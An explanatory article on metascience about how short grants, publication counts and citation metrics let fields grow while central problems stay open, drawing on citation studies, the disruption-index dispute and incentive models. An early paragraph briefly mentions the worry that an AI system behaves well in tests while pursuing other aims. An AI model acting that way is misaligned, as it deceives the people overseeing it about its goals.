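# Institutional incentives that let research output grow while central problems stay open

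## What it means for a field to grow while its central problem stays open

Institutional incentives in research are the rewards and penalties that funders, universities, journals and companies attach to what researchers do, such as grants, promotions and contracts that aren't renewed. Researchers in metascience, the study of how science works, have long suspected that some of these incentives make a field busier without bringing it closer to what its founders wanted. Such a field publishes more papers each year, trains more people and spends more money, but its main question stays open.

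Research output is anything countable that a field produces, including papers, citations, datasets, tools and trained people. In fusion energy research, journal articles on plasma physics are output. A field's central problem is the question or task by which its founders or funders said they would judge its success. For fusion energy, that task is building a power plant that delivers more electricity than it uses.

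An incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on a choice. If a funder renews three-year grants only for groups with recent papers, a physicist has a reason to pick an experiment that will finish within two years. A selection effect is a change in who or what remains in a field, and it can happen without anyone behaving differently. If the same funder drops every group that published little, the field ends up full of people who do quick experiments, even though the remaining groups work as they did before.

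AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when people cannot check the systems' work. Researchers disagree about which part of the problem is central. Some would say it is supervising a system whose answers no human can verify. Others worry most about a system that behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims, and still others think the faults of systems already in use deserve the most attention. Papers on AI safety have multiplied, and this disagreement affects how people judge them, since the same papers can look like steady progress on one view and a detour on another.

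### Large fields and the papers everyone cites

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) asked what happens to new ideas when a field publishes very many papers in one year. Their data, from the citation database Web of Science, covered about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations among them.

Chu and Evans had two reasons to expect that a field's growth could slow its progress. First, readers and reviewers with too much to read judge each new paper by its relation to work they already know. This gives authors reason to tie their papers to famous ones and to avoid ideas that nobody can place. Second, new papers can crowd each other out, which Chu and Evans explain with a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, the pile settles between them, and occasionally one grain sets off a slide across the whole pile.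 If grains fall fast, many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads far.

The citation data fit these expectations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data, citations moved towards the top as the yearly number of papers grew:

| Papers per year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
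| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of leading papers also changes less in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking a year later, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. The estimated correlation rises from 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 for one with 100,000. In a small field, a successful paper took a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% as readers slowly found it through other people's references. In the largest fields, new papers rarely reached the top 0.1%, and those that did took less than a year.

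Fields also get older as they get larger, so age might explain the pattern. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to separate the two effects. With the calendar year held constant, ten times as many papers still raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They also followed individual authors in electrical and electronic engineering. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the top papers. The field's current size mattered 16 to 30 times more than its size when the author entered it. So established authors changed their habits too, which counts against the explanation that the pattern comes only from newcomers with different habits replacing them.

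It is less clear how much this shows about progress. Chu and Evans write that they cannot rule out other causes. In their own example, the most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976, describes a way to measure small quantities of protein, and has ranked first every year since 1982. Yet hardly anyone would call molecular biology stagnant over those decades. A frozen list of citations is good evidence of where researchers' attention goes, but it doesn't show whether they have made progress on the field's central problem.

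### The dispute over disruptive papers

Chu and Evans also found that a smaller share of papers "disrupt" earlier work in larger fields. The share was about 49% in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. That result depends on a type of score that researchers now openly dispute.

The dispute began with a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the consolidation-disruption (CD) index and reported that scores had fallen steeply since 1945 for papers and since 1980 for patents. Curry and Waltman (2026) explain the idea behind the index in *Disruption eruption*. A work seems to have broken with the past if later papers cite it but not the sources it built on, and to have consolidated those sources if later papers cite them too.

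For a given paper and a window of, usually, five years, the calculation needs three counts. F is the number of later papers that cite the paper and none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite at least one of its references and skip the paper itself. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score ranges from −1 to +1. A paper with F = 10, B = 4 and R = 6 scores (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3. If a clerical or scanning error deleted the paper's reference list, B and R would both be zero, all 14 papers that cite it would count toward F, and its score would rise to 14/14, the maximum.

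Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that missing reference data produced the decline. A bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with the highest score, exactly 1, out of the 2023 paper's histograms, though they still counted in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed these works, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Since such gaps are more common in older records, they concluded that the decline mostly reflects better record-keeping.

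Park and co-authors had also compared the real citation network with randomly shuffled versions that kept each paper's number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found nearly the same decline in the shuffled networks, where no paper can be disruptive in any meaningful sense.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied to their critics by applying the critics' regression, which includes a separate term for works without references, to the original data. The predicted score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and an average Nobel-winning paper (0.131). On the shuffled networks, they answered that shuffling leaves R roughly intact, so a decline that comes through R will appear in both the real and shuffled networks. With a variant of the index that omits R,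 scores decline in the real networks but stay flat in the shuffled ones.

Their strongest point is that about a fifth of the critics' sample from SciSciNet, their main database of papers and an open substitute for the Web of Science, was not research. It included editorials, obituaries, book reviews and 26 Dr. Seuss books, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Such material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, a shift that alone could lower the average score even if scientists did nothing differently. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them.

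*Nature* published both the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The critique's 2024 title called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the published title makes a weaker claim, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption" (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026). *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation*, the same university's publicity, makes a stronger claim, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction.

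Park and colleagues seem to be right on the narrow question, since some decline in the index remains after works without references are removed. The size of that decline is less clear. With more than 20 million papers, nearly any slope is statistically significant, so the p-values the reply relies on do little to settle the matter. Outsiders also cannot easily rerun the analysis, because licence terms kept the paper-level Web of Science data out of the public files. Curry and Waltman see the dispute as a reason for more open methods in metascience.

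Other critics doubt that the index can be used to compare decades at all. Petersen (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, pointed out that reference lists have grown longer. A paper with 60 references gives later authors many more chances to cite one of them than a paper with 10, so B and R tend to rise and the score tends to fall, regardless of the paper's content. Park and colleagues cite a later analysis of 114 million papers that corrects for this and still finds a decline.

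Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure outright. They were responding to a paper in *Science* that linked falling disruption to ageing academics and the absence of mandatory retirement, which shows the kind of policy question the index is now used to address. Their objection is plausible given the formula, because a real breakthrough will get a low score if its readers keep citing its predecessors.

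### Whether the remaining problems are harder

All of these citation studies leave open the possibility that researchers solved the easier problems first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, give the best-known evidence for it, and they do it without citations. They start from an identity in growth economics:

rate of progress = research productivity × effective number of researchers

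If the rate of progress holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. The clearest case Bloom and colleagues give is computer chips. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern called Moore's law. They estimate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity by this measure is less than an eighteenth of what it was. They also found falling productivity in other industries, products and firms. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) cites an estimate from their working paper that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, which means that productivity halves over the same period.

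The result depends on counting progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, questions that benchmark. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 and going from a billion to two billion are each one doubling, though the second step adds a million times as many transistors. If progress is counted in transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. Neither measure suits a field with an all-or-nothing goal, such as a working fusion plant, because there is no growth rate to divide by the number of researchers.

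Harder ideas also need not stop a field from advancing, as the forum essay *Draft for comment* points out. Moore's law held for decades while research productivity collapsed, because chip makers kept adding researchers. This case counts against blaming every slowdown on academic incentives, since chip makers profit from better chips and gain little from a long publication list.

The Oxford Scientist reports that Park and co-authors ruled out a shortage of "low-hanging fruit" as an explanation for the decline they measured, and attributed part of the decline to researchers drawing on narrower areas of knowledge. Their citation score, the CD index, is weak evidence for ruling out that shortage because it does not measure how hard a problem was. A field that has run out of easy questions might well produce the same pattern of narrow, consolidating papers.

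### The three links between an incentive and a stalled field

To blame an incentive for an open problem, someone has to establish three links:

1. The incentive rewards activity, whether or not that activity bears on the central problem.
2. Researchers' choices or survival respond to it. Either people pick different work because of the reward, or those who ignore it lose their grants and jobs.
3. Work on the central problem suffers, in the sense that fewer people attempt it, or they attempt it less well, than would have done so without the incentive.

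A stalled field does not by itself prove that incentives caused the stall, or even that institutions reward work that doesn't solve the central problem. A hard enough problem would stay open even if funders paid only for results on it. Evidence that institutions reward other work lies in promotion criteria, grant conditions and the decisions of the people who apply them.

The second link can fail even where the rules plainly favour activity, since researchers may ignore the rules or may have wanted to do the same work anyway. Chu and Evans come fairly close to the right evidence by following the same authors over time, but those authors were responding to the size of their field. Chu and Evans say that universities reward quantity, and some economists go further and blame citation counting itself for stagnation, but Chu and Evans did not vary any reward to see what followed.

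The third link is the hardest to show, though it is the easiest to assume. Imagine a field that grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 over thirty years, while the number working on its central problem grows from 50 to 100. That number has doubled, even though the drop in share from a half to a tenth sounds like neglect. The popular, countable work may have brought in the money that pays for the extra 50, but it may also have drawn away the ablest students, who would otherwise have joined them. Separating these effects would take a comparison, such as the same field under a funder with different rules, or the same researchers before and after a rule changed.

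## Short grants and the need to show steady results

Most academic scientists pay for their research with grants that last a few years, and to keep a laboratory open they have to win the next grant before the current one runs out. A problem that takes fifteen years to solve fits badly into that schedule, so short grants are a plausible cause when a field stalls.

### One turn of the grant cycle

The best-studied example is the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of the country's medical research. R01s account for about half of the agency's spending on outside researchers, according to *Does peer review choose the best science?*, a study of 137,215 of these grants from 1980 to 2008. An R01 usually lasts three to five years, and its holder can apply to renew it.

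To get a grant to study how a protein misfolds, a biologist needs preliminary data, which are early results suggesting that her idea could work. She usually pays for this work with an earlier grant or her university's start-up funds. Without either, she can't pay for the experiment that would convince reviewers her project is feasible.

To apply for a grant, a researcher writes a proposal that lists her aims, timetable and publications so far. Reviewers may score it lower if she has published little, even if the aims are good. Writing the proposal also takes months that she could have spent on experiments.

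Each NIH institute generally funds applications in order of score until its budget runs out. In 2013 only 14% of applications succeeded, so a slightly worse score could mean that a lab hired no one that year. If the biologist's application is not funded, she loses the project and the money to pay her students and technicians.

Once a grant starts, a researcher reports on her progress every year. Funders seldom stop paying at this stage, so a bad year does her little immediate harm. But reviewers will later read her reports and papers, and she will find it awkward to drop the aims she promised if a better idea comes along.

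To renew a grant, a researcher competes again, and this time the reviewers see the results of her last grant. Renewals made up 44% of the grants in the 1980–2008 sample. If she has nothing to show, she can lose the grant, then the people she trained with it, and then the preliminary data they would have produced for her next application.

Renewals also provide the best evidence on how this system treats risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, analysed more than 100,000 R01 grants. They measured risk in four ways: whether a grant led to extreme outcomes, how disruptive the work was, how far the investigator had moved from earlier work, and how much the research stood out from the rest of its field. On all four measures, riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed, after controlling for characteristics of the investigator, institution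 and grant. The difference was larger for new investigators.

This is evidence that researchers' survival depends on avoiding risk, but the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) warn that evidence on NIH's caution relies on proxies for risk and that outside researchers cannot see the proposals NIH rejected. Azoulay (2023), writing about the same data, left open whether the penalty also exists when a researcher first applies for a grant. Disruptiveness scores are disputed, though the other three measures show a similar pattern.

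It is also hard to tell whether the lower renewal rate is a mistake. Risky projects presumably fail more often, so a funder that stops paying for failed projects will renew fewer risky ones even if its reviewers are not biased against risk.

### Two tasks, one of them measurable

Economists had a theory of this problem long before anyone had the grant data. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks and can measure only one of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

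In the simplest version of the model, the worker's personal cost depends only on total effort, so an hour costs the same whichever task it goes to. The worker also enjoys working up to a point and needs extra reward only beyond it. The employer pays

wage = α × measured performance + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the reward for each unit of measured performance.

Suppose the worker is a researcher who likes working up to 40 hours a week. Her cost of working, in the same units as her pay, is (total hours − 40)²/2. Her unmeasured task is working on the field's central problem, and her measured task is writing papers. On a fixed salary, with α at zero, she works 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she will spend 25 hours on the central problem and 15 on papers if her funder asks her to.

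Now the funder adds a reward of 10 for each hour's worth of papers. The researcher loses nothing and gains 10 for each hour she moves from the central problem to papers, so she moves all of them. She then adds hours until the burden of one more would equal its benefit to her, which happens at 50. The field gets 50 hours of papers a week instead of 15, and nobody works on its central problem.

A smaller reward doesn't solve this. At a reward of 1 she works 41 hours and still spends them all on papers. Her interest in the central problem keeps her working on it only while her pay is fixed. The two tasks then appeal to her equally, so any extra reward for papers makes her prefer papers.

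Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage with no bonus. They use the result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A builder in a hurry may skimp on courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot easily write into a contract.

The all-or-nothing answer comes from the assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out a more general case. Let P be the value to the funder of an extra hour on papers, H the value of an extra hour on the hard problem, and k the number of hours the hard problem loses for each extra hour on papers. Rewarding papers then makes sense only if

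P > k × H

Suppose an hour on the hard problem is worth three times as much to the funder as an hour on papers (H = 3P), and each extra hour on papers takes half an hour from the hard problem (k = 0.5). The funder then gains P and loses 1.5P for each extra hour on papers, so it should not reward them. But k can also be negative, as when writing up small results teaches a researcher methods she needs for the hard problem. Rewarding papers then helps with both. People who defend regular publication usually believe something like this. Whether they are right depends on the field, and the model can't determine it.

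Another remedy in the same paper is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. In research, this would mean paying some people by results and giving others a secure salary for work that is hard to measure.

More recently, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), on automated research and peer review, relied on the model for its claim that measurable rewards pull effort away from contributions that are harder to measure. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), which studied articles in biomedicine and chemistry, provides better evidence of what scientists do. Scientists passed up most chances of high-risk, high-impact work, yet they took more risks than they would have if they had only wanted to maximize citations. Prizewinners and scientists with top-cited articles used rare, risky strategies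 more often than others. Incentives therefore seem to push scientists towards safe work without fully determining their choices, perhaps because some also want a place in the history of their subject.

### Why a failed project looks like idleness

Paying every scientist a fixed salary, whatever their results, might protect work on hard problems, but some scientists might then do very little. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models this problem. In the model, the scientific community as a whole sets the rewards, deciding through its customs for hiring, funding and prestige how much each discovery should count. The community can see what scientists publish, but not how hard they worked or how risky their projects were, so it can't tell whether a scientist with no results tried something bold or was lazy.

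Each scientist in the model chooses a level of effort, e, and a level of risk, r, both between 0 and 1. In the main worked example, a project produces something publishable with probability e × (1 − r), and the average value of a publishable result is r. Average scientific output per person is therefore

output = e × r × (1 − r)

At full effort, a project with a risk of 0.3 succeeds 70% of the time and produces 0.21 on average. The average peaks at 0.25 when the risk is 0.5, then falls to 0.16 at a risk of 0.8 because too many projects fail. Science gains most if everyone works as hard as possible on projects that fail half the time.

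If the community could see effort, it could get exactly this outcome by paying 0.25 to everyone who did the agreed work, whether or not the project succeeded. In the example, a scientist's utility is the square root of pay minus 0.1 × e², where e is effort. The agreed effort is e = 1, so each scientist's utility would be √0.25 − 0.1, or 0.4.

The community cannot see effort, so if it paid all scientists equally, they could collect 0.25 for doing nothing. It therefore has to pay scientists more when they publish than when they don't. This gives them a reason to work, but it also means they earn less if a risky project fails, so they choose safer projects.

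The community could restore the balance with very large rewards for great discoveries. A planner who cared only about scientific output would do this and reach the maximum output of 0.25. But scientists' livelihoods would then depend heavily on luck, so they would choose a system that spreads rewards more evenly. Scientists are better off under that system than under the planner's, though output falls to about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum.

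Gross and Bergstrom apply this reasoning to funders who run special programmes for risky research but still ask applicants what their last grant produced. The two demands conflict, but combining them may be a reasonable compromise if outputs are all that anyone can verify. This makes it harder to blame bad design for the caution that short grants encourage. The model also suggests that funders could do better by observing effort, because the distortion disappears when effort is visible, even if risk stays hidden. A funder who knows from close contact that a lab has worked hard can forgive a failure.

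The proof covers only the case where effort changes the chance of a publishable result. For the case where effort also changes the result's quality, Gross and Bergstrom give only a second numerical example, which points the same way. All scientists in the model are alike, and each attempts a single project. Real labs can run a safe project alongside a risky one and can often publish something from a failed project, which should make risk easier to bear.

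Stephen Curry, in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, is not sure that scientists who take greater risks make more important discoveries. Many people assume they do, and the assumption is built into the model, where the average value of a publishable result rises with r. If it is wrong for a particular field, scientists in that field lose nothing by being cautious.

Caution can also spread through a selection effect. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates communities of labs over 1,000 rounds of research and selection. If risky projects rarely win support and are hard to publish, labs that pursue them succeed less often, and cautious labs can take over. In the simulations, larger rewards for risky successes made risk-taking labs more likely to take over. The same rewards would also encourage existing scientists to switch to risky projects, so a funder who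 raised them and saw more risky work would still not know whether selection or scientists' own choices had caused the earlier caution.

### Three years or twelve

An invented example can separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. Suppose a hard project has a 10% chance of success in each three-year period. If the funder renews only labs that succeed, a lab with a three-year grant has a 10% chance of solving the problem before its funding ends. A lab funded for twelve years has four periods to try. The chance that all four fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so this lab has about a 34% chance of solving the problem.

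The long grant is more than three times as likely to succeed, but it can cost four times as much. With the same money, the funder could give four labs three years each. If each lab has an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is also 0.344. Length gives no advantage in this calculation, so long grants need some other justification.

Short grants may leave central problems open partly because they affect which projects labs choose. If a lab head has a 10% chance of keeping her grant with a hard project and a 90% chance with a routine one, she will probably choose the routine one. A funder that awards four short grants may then support four labs that never attempt the hard problem, so none of them has any chance of solving it.

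Learning may matter even more. Suppose a lab spends its first years building equipment and ruling out wrong approaches, so its chance of success is 2% in the first three-year period, then 8%, 15% and 25% in the next three. One lab funded for twelve years has a 42.5% chance of success, or 1 − (0.98 × 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.75). Four labs funded for three years each, none of which learns from the others, have a 7.8% chance that at least one succeeds, or 1 − 0.98⁴. The real gap would be smaller, because labs publish and their staff move to other labs, so some of the learning would survive a closure.

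### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) comes closest to testing the effects of patient funding. It compares life scientists under two American systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. NIH grantees have shorter review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance, and a failed project is likely to count against them at renewal.

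Hughes investigators are exceptional scientists, so simply comparing them with NIH-funded scientists would prove little. Azoulay and colleagues used two methods to make the comparison fairer. The first, propensity-score weighting, uses scientists' records to estimate how likely each was to receive a Hughes appointment, then gives more weight to the NIH-funded scientists with higher estimates.

The second method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over time. For example, if Hughes investigators went from two highly cited papers each to four after their appointment, while similar NIH-funded scientists went from two to three over the same years, the estimated effect of the appointment would be one extra paper each. The control group's rise suggests that the Hughes investigators would have gained the other paper anyway.

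Hughes investigators produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new questions. This second finding is more relevant to risk-taking, because extra resources alone could have produced more good papers on the same subjects.

The main objection is that the institute chose its investigators for their promise, and the selectors may have known things that no publication record contains. Suppose two scientists have identical records, but one also has a remarkable unpublished result. If the institute appoints her because of it, her output will jump after the appointment, as it would have done anyway. Weighting by past records cannot remove this difference, and neither can comparing changes over time, because the jump coincides with the appointment. A lottery among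 equally strong finalists would avoid the problem, but the institute did not use one.

A Hughes appointment also combines several advantages, including prestige, patient funding and freedom to change topic, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. High-impact articles measure what other scientists found useful or interesting. Showing that Hughes investigators were more likely to solve a problem that scientists in their field had already identified would take different evidence.

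The study supports the view that researchers respond to how they are funded, and it gives some reason to think that patient funding leads to better work. It doesn't show what would happen if NIH lengthened every grant, because most NIH grantees are not scientists the institute would consider.

### The case for stopping early

Supporters of patient funding often cite scientists whom funders failed. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers begin with the problems that Katalin Karikó faced while doing pioneering work related to mRNA-based drugs, and they count pressure for quick results among the causes of risk aversion in research funding. Her case shows that a funding system can undervalue very important work, but it cannot show how often patient funding succeeds, because scientists who had the same problems with ideas that never worked don't become famous examples.

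Short grant cycles end failing projects, which funders can rarely identify at the start. In a modified version of the invented example, half of all hard projects are hopeless and the other half have a 20% chance of success in each three-year period. A new project still has a 10% chance in its first period, but each failure makes it more likely that the project is hopeless. After three failed periods, the probability that it can succeed at all has dropped from 50% to 34%, and its chance of success in the next period is only 6.8%, so a new project is a better use of the money.

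This reverses the conclusion from the learning example, where a lab's chances improved with time. A problem such as AI alignment might follow either pattern, and a funder considering a lab that has failed for three years often can't tell which.

Funders who promise to be patient can also become less willing to start radical projects. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf make this argument about investors in new companies in *Innovation Policies*. An investor who promises to tolerate early failure will want a larger share of the company in return, and that share grows as the idea becomes more radical. For the most radical ideas the share is too large, so only investors who remain free to pull out will back them. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, by the same economists, adds that competition for entrepreneurs could lead every investor to offer tolerant terms, which would leave the most experimental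 projects with no money.

Public funders take no share in a company, so for them, supporting projects for longer would mean starting fewer new ones. The money for twelve three-year grants can support twelve labs for three years or three labs for twelve years. Starting many projects is also valuable because, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, it is almost impossible to know a new technology's potential without investing in stages and learning along the way.

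Some data from the same industry support patient funding. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, measured how willing venture capital investors were to keep funding underperforming companies. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for ventures with a high risk of failure. But the sample includes only companies that later went public, so it omits the radical ventures that tolerant investors refused to back at the outset, which are the ones that worry Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf. The Howard Hughes comparison has a similar gap, because it follows scientists who received patient funding and leaves out other work the institute could have started with the same money.

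## Publication and citation counts as career targets

A scientist with a patient funder still needs a job and, later, a promotion. Hiring and promotion committees rarely have time to read everything the candidates have written, so they often rely on counts of papers and citations. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research organisation CNRS had published an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Part of this rise may come from bigger teams, because every co-author can list the same paper. Even so, a candidate with 12 papers in 2013 was competing against people with almost twice as many.

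Committees also use the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. A scientist whose five papers have 10, 6, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3. If she cites the fourth paper once in her next article, it reaches 4 citations and her h-index rises to 4.

Some governments have written publication and citation counts into their rules. From 1995, Australia divided part of its research funding among universities according to how much their staff published. Under a 2010 reform, Italian scientists must normally exceed set numbers of papers and citations before they can apply for a professorship.

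According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A paper count can be informative while nobody aims at it, because scientists with many ideas and steady habits tend to publish more. Once a job depends on the count, scientists have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which may have little to do with better research. Smaldino and McElreath describe a demonstration in which researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations to their own work and posted them on a university server. The researchers' h-indices on Google Scholar rose sharply.

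### Splitting papers, gaming citations and choosing safer questions

The simplest way to raise a paper count is to split one study into several papers. A chemist who has tested a catalyst on three reactions can report them in one article or in three short ones. Writing three gives reviewers and readers more to get through, but the experiments are the same.

A researcher can raise her citation count by citing her own work where it isn't relevant, or by joining a citation club, an informal group whose members cite each other. This makes citation counts less useful for choosing between candidates. But adding a reference takes only seconds, so she still has nearly as much time for hard problems as before.

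She can also choose a safer question that will almost certainly give her something to publish before her next job application. Of the three responses, this one does the most to keep a central problem open, because it changes what the field studies. It is also the hardest to detect, because a citation database contains split papers and self-citations but no record of a project that nobody started. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) describes gaming and the avoidance of risky topics as much-debated effects of research metrics, and adds that until recently the evidence for them was mainly anecdotal.

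### How careless methods spread without cheating

Counts can lower the quality of research even when no scientist responds to them. Smaldino and McElreath show this in a simulation of 100 labs, where every lab is honest and none changes its methods to publish more.

Each lab has two characteristics. Its power, W, is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. Its effort, e, is the care it takes to avoid false positives, which are reports of effects that don't exist. Effort runs from 1 to 100, and careful work is slow, so a lab's chance of starting a new study in any time step is

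1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

When a lab tests a false hypothesis, the probability that it gets a positive result anyway is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate (α) of 5%. Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

Applying these rules to labs with the same power but different effort gives the following yields from new hypotheses:

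| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings published per 100 time steps | False findings published per 100 time steps | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It even publishes more true findings, because it tests more hypotheses and its statistical power doesn't depend on its effort. But 8 of its findings are true and 60 are false, and a reader can't tell which are which.

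At the end of each time step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten labs again, and the one that has gained most from its publications founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's methods with occasional small random changes, as students who start their own labs keep the habits they learned. Careless labs publish more and so have more descendants. Over a million time steps, average effort falls and most published findings end up false. When Smaldino and McElreath instead held effort constant and let power change, the labs ended up with methods that supported every hypothesis they tested.

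Replication, in which one lab repeats another's study, did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, even under very favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, and a replication brought half as much credit as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had brought. Replications rose from 1% of all studies to about 8%. When half of all studies had to be replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

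Replication fails in this simulation because only the best of ten labs founds a new one. When replications are common, careful labs can do better on average, since careless ones often suffer the penalty for a failed replication. But the very best labs tend to be careless ones whose false findings nobody happened to check. A real field will resemble the simulation more if a few stars train most of the next generation than if many moderately successful labs do.

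Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in real research, using 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences covering 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies reviewed had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although statisticians had complained about low power since 1962. That fits the model, but researchers could also be misunderstanding power or unable to afford larger samples. Smaldino and McElreath did not test the model's full range of possible settings, and they acknowledge that real careers also depend on the importance of a scientist's topic and the esteem of her peers.

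Smaldino and McElreath's simulation explains why a field might publish unreliable findings, but not why a central problem stays open. Every new hypothesis in it has the same chance of being true, takes the same time to test at a given level of effort, and earns the same reward. In their discussion, they suggest that scientists who spend years on a difficult question may lose their jobs to those who publish shallower work. This is plausible, but testing it would require simulated labs that can choose between easy and hard questions.

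### Why new ideas earn few citations at first

In *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020) blame the rise of citation counts for a slowdown in science. They divide the life of a scientific idea into three phases and describe how much impact scientists get for their work in each.

During exploration, a few scientists try out a new idea and mostly learn where it doesn't work. They publish little of this work, and few people cite it. If the idea turns out well, a breakthrough phase follows, in which many scientists join and earn a lot of citations. In the last phase, incremental advance, they work out the remaining details. These add less and less to knowledge, but by then so many people work on the idea that even minor papers get cited. A scientist who wants citations therefore has reason to join an idea late.

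In 1967, biologists reported a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park that survived unusually high temperatures. The paper received only a few citations, so a committee that judged the biologists by their citations in 1970 would have seen little reason to promote them. In 1976, other scientists isolated the enzyme with which the bacterium copies its DNA, and again few people noticed. In the 1980s, the biochemist Kary Mullis invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a piece of DNA millions of times. It needed repeated heating, which destroyed the enzymes then in use. The enzyme from the hot spring bacterium survived the heat, so a machine could run the whole procedure, and PCR is now an essential tool wherever scientists analyse DNA.

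In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied a large sample of papers and measured novelty by whether a paper's references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but not in the first few years. Committees usually have only those first years' citations to go on, especially when they judge young scientists.

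Some risky projects never produce a paper. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a study of biomedicine and chemistry by Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, concludes that an innovative paper is more likely to have a high impact than a conservative one, but that the extra reward doesn't make up for the risk of failing to publish (quoted by Bhattacharya and Packalen). Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a paper with 10 citations, and a bold one has a 40% chance of producing a paper with 20. The safe project would average 9 citations and the bold one 8.

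Bhattacharya and Packalen took 191,354 biomedical papers from 2001 and identified the 20% that used the newest ideas. By 2015, these papers tended to have more citations than the rest, which seems to contradict their claim that citation counts put novel work at a disadvantage. But the sample contains only projects that led to a paper, and the papers had 14 years to collect citations. Some of the papers on new ideas may also have come from the breakthrough phase, when citations are plentiful.

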